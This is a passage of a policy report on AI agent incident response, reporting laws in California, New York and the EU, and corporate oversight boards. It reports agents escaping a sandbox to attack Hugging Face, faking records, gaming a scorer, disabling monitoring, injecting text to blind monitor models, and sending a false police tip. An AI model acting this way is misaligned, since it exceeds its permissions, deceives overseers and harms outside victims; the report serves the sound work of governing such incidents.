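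The value of a signature depends on what the signer knows. The leaders who handled OpenAI's server failure in July didn't know about the agents' message board, so they might well have signed off on the restart. Being "satisfied" is also a loose standard, and the executive who signs may have already promised customers a release date. An organisation that uses one assessment for many runs should at least repeat it when the model becomes much more capable or gets a new tool.

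### Detect: monitors and attacks on them

To monitor agents, the organisation first defines what each one may do. It then watches the model's reasoning and outputs, the software that connects the model to its tools, the machine it runs on, and the network. The agencies also suggest "canaries", bait such as a fake password that no legitimate task would use. If an agent uses the password, the organisation does not need to interpret its motives to know that it has left its permitted area.

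OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to computing, but staff time may be the tighter limit. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* notes that narrow detection rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones exhaust staff with alarms about legitimate work. It recommends sending data about agents to the security tools that staff already use, because a separate system becomes "a second console nobody watches". Monitoring also reduces privacy somewhat once an agent works for real customers, since whoever checks its reasoning may be reading their correspondence.

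The monitors also need protection, because a monitor is often a language model and an agent could write text that causes it to ignore what follows. The agencies advise treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor and keeping logs where agents can't alter them. People and AI systems should also try to defeat the monitors. This takes skilled staff who did not build the monitors, and a small testing company may not have them.

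### Respond: evidence and shutdown

An investigator needs tamper-resistant, time-stamped records to reconstruct what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. The organisation should also keep intermediate versions of a model in training. The agencies want people to verify the key facts and want models from a different family to cross-check them. A model from another developer would have been a safer choice than GPT-5.6 Sol for the Hugging Face transcripts.

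The advice to preserve evidence can conflict with the advice to use machines only once. A company that destroys each machine after a run must first copy the records elsewhere, and storing many versions of a large model is expensive.

Privacy is a more serious problem. Participants in NIST's May workshop noted that the prompts, outputs and records of tool use that investigators need may contain sensitive information, according to MeriTalk. The agencies limit preservation to the records an investigation requires, but nobody knows beforehand which ones those will be. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review recommend reconciling evidence rules with privacy duties before an incident. One way would be to keep all records sealed for a fixed period and open only those of the agents under investigation.

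The organisation needs a shutdown policy that specifies which events stop an agent. According to The Vanguard USA, these should include failed controls, failed monitors and unintended activity by the agent. A monitor failure warrants stopping the run because the agent might have caused it. The system should automatically stop the affected agents and pause similar ones, while staff cancel any passwords the agents obtained and look for hidden ways back in. ExecutiveGov reported from the workshop that cutting off one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through several connected services.

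A false alarm could interrupt a training run that occupies thousands of chips. But workshop participants warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can react, so waiting for an engineer's approval is risky too. A reasonable compromise is to pause a suspicious run while a person checks it, as long as the pause reaches every copy. OpenAI's shutdown in July missed one version of its main model.

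### Recover: checks before a restart

Before agents resume, the organisation should rebuild their environment from verified copies made before the incident, which are hard to identify if nobody knows when the trouble began. It should also fix or report any flaws the agents exploited, and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown controls all work. Replaying the incident is a good minimum test of the new controls, but it only shows that they would catch the same sequence again. In July, OpenAI closed the route its agents had used, and the agents found another within about a day.

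The agencies add a precaution they call "training-safe recovery" for incidents during training. Suppose a model has earned rewards in runs where it escaped its test machine. The model may keep the habit if the developer continues training as before, but penalising it whenever a monitor catches an escape may teach it to avoid the monitor instead. The agencies ask developers to design a recovery that avoids both outcomes, which may mean going back to an earlier version of the model and losing days or weeks of expensive computing. They don't explain how to tell whether the habit has gone, and no reliable test for that exists yet.

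Management then records its decision to restart and the risk it has accepted. This record lets people check later whether leaders knew about a problem, which is useful even if it makes leaders more cautious about signing.

### Report: victims, government and the public

The developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including systems the agent only passed through to reach another target, and give their security staff a timeline and transcripts. Someone has to remove other victims' data from the transcripts first. To share this information quickly, the developer needs contracts with its evaluators and suppliers that permit it.

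When reporting to government, the organisation first meets its legal duties and then voluntarily shares information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The agencies ask it to concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, because other developers can learn little about preventing a repeat from a list of damaged computers. The slides on the Frontier Model Forum's practice, from the May workshop at NIST, distinguish this sort of continuing exchange, which helps everyone learn, from a formal notice to an authority. The exchange takes staff time, and a company may fear that what it discloses will be used in a lawsuit. The legal basis for sharing was also uncertain, because the US law on sharing cyber information was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

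The last practice is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The agencies set no specific deadline, which leaves time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it, but a company could also cite that flexibility to delay disclosure until its next product launch.

The legal advice in the National Law Review is for companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to keep the reports confidential in court. This is sound advice for the client, but a lawyer worried about losing that protection may object to sending the findings to a victim or a competitor. A company can reduce this conflict by keeping the factual timeline separate from legal advice, so that it can share the timeline at once.

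### Whether voluntary advice will change anything

A developer can ignore all ten practices without penalty, or claim to follow them when nobody has checked. The agencies left severity scores to future work, so two companies could rate the same escape very differently.

Although the practices are voluntary, they can acquire legal force indirectly. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A court could hardly blame OpenAI for not following the advice in July, before it was issued in October, but a developer whose agents escape in 2027 will find it harder to explain why it let them share an unmonitored server.

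Insurers and courts usually act after the damage is done. Voluntary advice makes sense for the design of monitors, since the technology changes too fast for a statute to specify it. But telling victims requires no new technology, so binding reporting laws and the White House's demand for disclosure can do more there than voluntary advice.

### Whether it neglects the people agents reach

The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that the document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, while none of the outside organisations affected in 2026 was doing either when it was hit. He also points out that the agencies' list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which agents act in other companies' systems. A developer can cancel only the passwords it controls, so the victim has to cancel any access that its own systems have granted.

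Several practices benefit victims, above all the duties to notify them, share transcripts and accept their reports. Other guidance is written for organisations that incidents could affect. The cybersecurity agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK have issued advice on securing AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*. TechNation reported that the risks it covers include records too obscure to follow and agents that gradually accumulate permissions.

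On 30 November CISA also warned organisations about criminals who use AI agents to attack them. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA advised organisations to keep logs on a separate, protected platform and decide in advance who is authorised to contain an attack. CISA found that AI agents make attacks faster and more numerous but exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks. The same defences should therefore help against an agent that has escaped from a laboratory.

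They would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who received a false tip through a public form that worked as intended. In a case like that, the victim depends on the developer to notice and call, but an organisation can prepare for the call. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests checking whether an incident plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to contact and what to ask for. Although the October practices give victims no plan of their own, most of the missing advice is ordinary security work that organisations should be doing anyway.

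### Whether manipulated agents belong in the definition

TechRadar also complains that the definition excludes agents misled by planted text. There is good reason to separate these cases from those in which an agent breaks out of a test on its own. Existing rules on cyberattacks already cover hijacked agents, and investigators need to find the attacker. After a breakout, they need to examine how the developer trained and contained the agent. Mixing the two would make it harder to learn whether models are becoming more likely to exceed their instructions.

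Still, an agent that obeys hidden text from any stranger has a fault that its developer should fix. The exclusion also gives developers an incentive to blame an unknown attacker, particularly if a control incident would be more embarrassing. It would be better to collect both kinds of report in one place and record the suspected cause separately, so that staff could correct that record later. The advice on limited permissions and quick shutdown applies equally well to a hijacked agent, and developers should follow it without waiting to settle the cause.

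### What NIST plans next

On 2 November NIST published Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop and the views of its more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice that announced it, lists plans to revise the general incident guidance, SP 800-61, and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The possible second part of that guidance, on misuse and malfunction, is the most relevant to the gaps in the October definition. The agent that deletes tax records on a careless order would fit there, since it was not attacked and did not exceed its instructions.

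NIST is also considering changes to SP 800-92, its guidance on logs, so that organisations record events in a model's life cycle and where its data came from. It plans to set up a standing community to exchange lessons and rehearse incidents, and a task group of developers and evaluators to work on containing capable agents. ExecutiveGov reported that some of the task group's members had already commented on the October practices.

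The plans have no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) dates the last two revisions of SP 800-61 to 2012 and 2025. Another 13-year wait seems unlikely given the present interest, but developers released new models every few weeks in 2026, so many more would be out before even a two-year revision was finished.

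## What the laws of California, New York and the EU make reportable

The federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary, but a few laws require developers to report. California's has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for the largest general-purpose models. Lawmakers defined the reportable events narrowly, mostly by the harm they cause, so the laws cover few of the year's incidents with AI agents.

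### California's four kinds of incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
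2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. If an agent broke into a bank's computers and caused $900 million of damage without injuring anyone,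 the event would not be any of the first three kinds of reportable incident.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This shorter deadline applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents. OpenAI would not have had to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account under this rule, because the danger came from a user, not from a model out of control.

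The report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. A company could write one in an afternoon, so the 15 days are mainly for finding out what happened.

A "large" frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the statute sets no fine if they don't.

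### New York's shorter clock

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of the act used different thresholds, such as death or serious injury to 100 or more people. Because the definitions now match, a developer can assess once whether an event is reportable in both states.

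New York and California start the reporting period at different points. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to support a "reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose engineers find strong but incomplete evidence on 1 March, and the company confirms the incident on 20 March. The report would be due in New York by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York kept the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

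Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Fees on developers will fund the office, which can issue regulations, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and victims can't sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance information publisher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* states that the act exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

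In both states, the reporting deadline starts only once an incident is discovered, so neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days that Anthropic took to find the false police tip. California requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but each developer decides how good its detection needs to be.

### Two sets of rules in the EU

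The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to report these incidents to the national authority in the country where they occurred. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for everything else. The duties for high-risk systems are still being phased in.

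This definition covers some events that California's law doesn't. If a recruitment system unlawfully rejects women, the provider may have to report it in the EU even though nobody has been hurt. But Article 73 rarely covers agents that escape from a developer's laboratory, because an unreleased model in a hacking test isn't normally a high-risk product on the EU market.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

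"Undue delay" is vague, so the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, which can be reportable even if nobody is injured.

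| | California | New York | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, with a link to New York | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, with cybersecurity breaches listed in the code |
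| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | Set in national law | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

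### Five events under the definitions

The next table applies these definitions to three real events from 2026 and two hypothetical ones. The EU column uses the rules for general-purpose models, because Article 73 probably wouldn't cover any of the five.

| Event | California and New York | Words that decide it | EU | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to California officials, but arguable | "Death or bodily injury"; "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Probably yes | A "serious" cybersecurity breach |
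| An OpenAI model gets into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | No | "Death or bodily injury" | Probably not | "Serious" |
| Claude sends a false tip to the police | No | Deception "against the frontier developer" | No | "Serious" harm |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | "Results in death or bodily injury" | Yes, under the code | Copying-out of weights |
| A model deceives its developer during training | Yes, if the danger is great enough | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | Not until harm follows | "Leads to" |

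Claude's false tip deceived the police, not Anthropic, so it can't be the fourth kind of incident under California's law. The Medicare access was an intrusion into a government system, but it did no known serious harm. An ordinary person would easily recognise both events as something a government should know about.

Stolen weights produce the strangest result, because a developer must report the theft to California only once it has led to death or injury, even if the weights are worth billions of dollars. A thief might use the copied model a year later to design an attack, and by the time a report was due, it could be too late to warn other targets. The part of SB 53 that protects employees who raise concerns defines the same event to include damage to or loss of property.

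Legislators amended the bill to narrow the definition of a critical safety incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the amendments reduced some categories "to those that actually result in harm". Deception is the only category left that doesn't require harm.

Deception during training is reportable only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophic harm. A model that falsifies the logs engineers check, to hide attempts to copy itself to an outside server, probably meets this test, because a model that can evade its developer in this way is closer to one that could do catastrophic harm. A model that hides a failed software test to get a better score probably doesn't. In cases between these two, the company decides what is "material", and it has a reason to judge leniently.

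OpenAI disclosed in October that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Those events may or may not have been reportable. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported them to California, because the state keeps such reports confidential.

### Why officials excluded the Hugging Face breach

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported, citing Politico, that the similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

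Snow was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident. The agents committed a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, but they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind is harder to dismiss. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. Some agents faked parts of their own records, and many looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer, which nobody had asked them to do.

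OpenAI could answer that the scorer was part of an exam and not a safety control, and that the faked records were small experiments that didn't make a catastrophe more likely. That argument is reasonable but not obviously correct. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published the details, and the office hasn't publicly announced any change of view since.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to GovAI. The most likely reason is the code's category for cybersecurity breaches. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so it might have had grounds to argue that the duty didn't apply, but others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. GovAI points out that the EU still doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

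Governor Gavin Newsom's office defended SB 53 to Mission Local, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute requires a yearly review of definitions from 2027, but only of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not of "critical safety incident", the definition that excluded the breach. Legislators would need another bill to change that definition. OpenAI itself has asked for a stronger law, and new proposals followed in November.

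### Who reads the reports

In California, anyone can report a critical safety incident through the online portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but very few outsiders could tell whether an event qualifies as one.

The public will see little of these reports. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, though officials may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) noted that even these copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York's equivalent starts a year later.

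Confidentiality can keep criminals from learning about weaknesses that a report may describe, but it also makes compliance hard to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing happened, the definition was too narrow or companies withheld reports.

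Both states may also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of their own reporting rules. The standard can be a guidance document. In California, a developer that opts in and then fails to meet the standard violates state law, so voluntary federal advice could become binding. The October practices are a poor candidate in their present form because a substitute must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's rules, and the practices set no deadline for telling a government.

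### Realised harm or near misses

The EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm that has already happened, as do three of California's four kinds of reportable incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both harm and near misses, but notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

Harm makes a good legal trigger because people can usually agree on whether it occurred. A company knows whether someone died, and a prosecutor can prove it. Identifying a near miss requires a judgement about what might have happened, and a company that judged honestly but wrongly could be fined.

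The drawback is that the authorities learn about a dangerous fault only after it has hurt someone. When OpenAI made its decision on 27 June, staff knew that agents were probing the company's network. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If the probing had been reportable as a near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, before the attack. Under a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived on 12 July, during the attack.

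Even the faster report might not have prevented anything, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review reports but not stop a test. But an official could have called to ask why the agents were still running, and someone senior at OpenAI would have had to answer.

Supporters of near-miss reporting often point to aviation. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It has been run since 1976 by NASA, which doesn't license or punish pilots. NASA staff remove identifying details from the reports, then share the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify for this protection.

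A pilot who drifted to the wrong altitude because two dials looked alike therefore has good reason to report it. If forty others report the same confusion, the manufacturer can change the dials before anyone crashes.

Some of this would work for AI. A body with no power to fine developers could collect near misses, while a regulator dealt separately with serious harm. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends a hybrid system that includes compulsory reports to an independent outside body. Engineers may be afraid to report a server they misconfigured themselves, so the protection that aviation gives pilots would suit them too.

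The comparison does not hold for anonymity, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier AI companies. A report that removes the company's name but mentions 1,200 agents on a shared message board would still point to OpenAI. California's anonymised summaries will have the same problem.

Pilots also tend to notice when another aircraft comes too close, and they would die in a collision. A developer may not discover a near miss until it searches millions of transcripts, and the people at risk may work for a different company. AI also changes faster than aircraft do. A lesson about a cockpit dial can be useful for decades, but a developer may have replaced the model before anyone reads the report.

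These are reasons to adapt the aviation system, but they don't justify requiring reports only after someone is injured. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

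### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's policy brief of 18 September, by Zaheed Kara, responds to these gaps in the American and European rules. It recommends that policymakers:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
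4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation matters less in California than it might appear, because SB 53 already covers internal use and a model that deceives its developer during training. The law's wording about harm limits what is reportable, so adding "training and evaluation" while keeping "death or bodily injury" would still have excluded the Hugging Face breach.

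Better tracing would help victims most. If agents had been required to carry an identifying mark, the US Department of Education could have learned which company to call about the attempt to hack its website. But a capable agent might remove the mark, and criminals wouldn't add one, so tracing would still require the developer's own records.

The recommendations also depend on one another. An independent investigator, for example, can do little if the company has deleted the logs. The last recommendation costs the least and would help even if legislators rejected the rest. Under California's present law, a developer that files a perfect report doesn't then have to tell the office whether it has repaired anything.

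### Systems below the frontier

A law that uses a threshold of computing operations to decide which models it covers does not cover smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, responded to the RAISE Act by arguing that legislators should consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

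Anthropic's false tip supports their argument, because Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent it, may not reach the threshold. A small model with access to email and a company's bank account can do more immediate damage than a much larger one that only answers questions.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded SB 53, he similarly warned that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to KQED. SB 53, which he later signed, also applies only to models above a computing threshold. It encourages reports about less powerful models but doesn't require them.

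The threshold does have advantages. A developer can usually calculate before training whether the law will apply, and a small company can tell without a lawyer that it won't. A test based on autonomy would be much vaguer, because the same model may answer questions in one product and run a warehouse in another.

Matias and Zhang would therefore spread reporting across the supply chain. If someone downloads an open model and builds an agent with it, the business using the agent will see problems that the model's developer may never see. They also want reporting to be cheap and simple, because a small business, such as a dental practice whose booking agent has deleted a week of appointments, won't complete a form designed for a company like OpenAI.

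The laws could sensibly keep the detailed duties for the largest developers and add a basic one for everyone else. Any business whose agent enters someone else's system without permission could be required to tell the owner promptly. The business wouldn't need to know how many operations went into training the model to tell whether this duty applied.

### Too many reports

The main practical objection to broader rules is that officials would receive more trivial cases than they could handle. OpenAI and Anthropic are already investigating tens of thousands of cases, which suggests how many reports there could be. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts create considerable work for the people who check them, and that balancing sensitivity against this burden may become harder as systems grow.

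If companies sent California 20,000 minor reports a year and an official spent half an hour reading each, the reading would take 10,000 hours, or the work of about six people. A state could afford this, but six people reading about failed software tests might overlook an important report. Companies would also spend far longer preparing the reports than officials would spend reading them, and some of that time would come from engineers who could be fixing the faults.

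Nobody has settled how to count incidents, either. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a regulator would surely want a single report rather than 700. But if a developer can treat every escape from the same faulty test as one incident, it has little reason to report the later ones.

Legislators can avoid most of this with different rules for different events. Developers could be required to report within 72 hours whenever an agent acts on an outside person or system without permission. This rule would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the police tip. Such an action is almost as easy to establish as an injury, because the developer can check its logs to see where the agent went. The theft of weights should have the same deadline. For near misses that stay inside the company, a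 quarterly list with a few lines on each would be enough, unless an agent disabled its monitoring or gained control of the machines around it, which should require a full report.

Such a rule would still produce some pointless reports, for example when an agent submits an empty contact form on a stranger's website. Officials can close that case in a minute, and the little extra work is worth it if they no longer have to rely on the victim to tell them about the next serious escape.

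Automated monitoring will also miss some incidents however low the threshold is. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A system that takes reports only from developers would miss many of these, so the public channels in California and New York are worth keeping even if most of the reports they receive are mistaken.

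### The White House and the stock market

The White House has sought disclosure without waiting for legislation. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip and the visa applications, the administration's AI task force demanded that companies disclose such incidents immediately.

A demand to report incidents "immediately" needs a definition and a penalty to work as a rule, even if it sounds stricter than a 72-hour deadline. Mission Local noted in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, so a company that disagreed about what counted as an incident would be arguing with officials over a request. Developers have other reasons to comply, because the government is a large customer and they have all seen how it treated Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. This pressure can produce quick disclosures, but it is unpredictable, and officials could apply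 it less firmly to a company they liked.

Securities law separately requires US companies with publicly traded securities to disclose events that would matter to a reasonable investor. These companies seldom name AI incidents. One study found only 4 of 307 incidents (1.3%) named in US securities filings.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these filings, define what makes an AI incident material. Their examples include systematic model failures, major service outages and errors that require widespread repairs for customers. They base the proposal on the commission's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents.

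Clearer guidance would probably raise the number of disclosures, but it could not replace a safety law. The low count doesn't prove that companies broke the rules, because an incident can be serious for its victim without affecting a large company's profits. Securities filings are useful for incidents large enough to threaten the business. To cover what happened to the police in Philadelphia, a law would have to base reporting on the harm to those affected.

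## Oversight bodies that companies create: Axon, Anthropic and OpenAI

Incident reports reach officials after something has gone wrong. An oversight body inside or attached to a company could act earlier, while managers are still deciding whether to sell a product or continue a test. Axon, Anthropic and OpenAI have each created one. Comparing them requires knowing who appoints the members, what they may see, whether they may publish, and whether they can stop a product.

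### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had a 12-member AI ethics board. In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser, which police would use only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, according to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

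On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and activate them through constant AI surveillance. The board's former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

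Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had opposed the trial, so at least one of the nine must have voted for it. That person could accept an armed drone under strict conditions but objected to the company ignoring its promise to ask the board first.

*Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reported that Axon halted the project the same day. The embarrassment of losing three-quarters of the board stopped Smith after the board's vote had failed to. However, members can use the threat of resignation only once. Axon later set up another advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and by September 2023 the company had bought a maker of military drones.

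The board had achieved a good deal before it broke up. Its members credited it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. They saw products at the planning stage, when they were easy to change, and could state their views publicly. But the members were "advisory only", and advice is most effective before a company has made a decision.

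### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep them to that purpose. The trust has five seats, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says their job is to select directors and advise the board and management. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the trust added a Harvard astrophysicist in October 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

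Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, including the election of the other three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

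The trust helps choose four of the board's seven directors, but it can fill only three of those seats alone. It nominates the fourth director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* predicts that the founders will control the committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that one holder controls. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

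If the board had to decide whether to delay a new model for two months of extra tests, the three directors the trust picked on its own might vote for the delay and the three the founders picked might vote against it. A director who needed both sides' approval to join the board would then cast the deciding vote. Requiring both approvals may be a good way to find a moderate, but a candidate who alarmed the founders would probably never get the seat.

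The founders also have a way to remove the trust altogether. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this would take the approval of all seven and a majority of the voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warns there that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether a model is safe. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. (An S-1 is the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.)

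Requiring unanimity offers some protection, since a single dissenting founder could save the trust. According to thezvi, employees also get their special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most votes may be less interested in a quick profit. Still, a trustee who knows that the founders can abolish the trust has a reason to be selective about which disputes to take on.

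Outsiders can't easily judge what powers the trustees have short of changing the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust agreement is secret and that the trust doesn't have to make public filings. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But a law professor who studied the prospectus said he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

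The trustees' clearest power is therefore to elect directors who would overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Electing new directors might work for a launch planned months ahead, but it would be far too slow for a test in which agents had already escaped.

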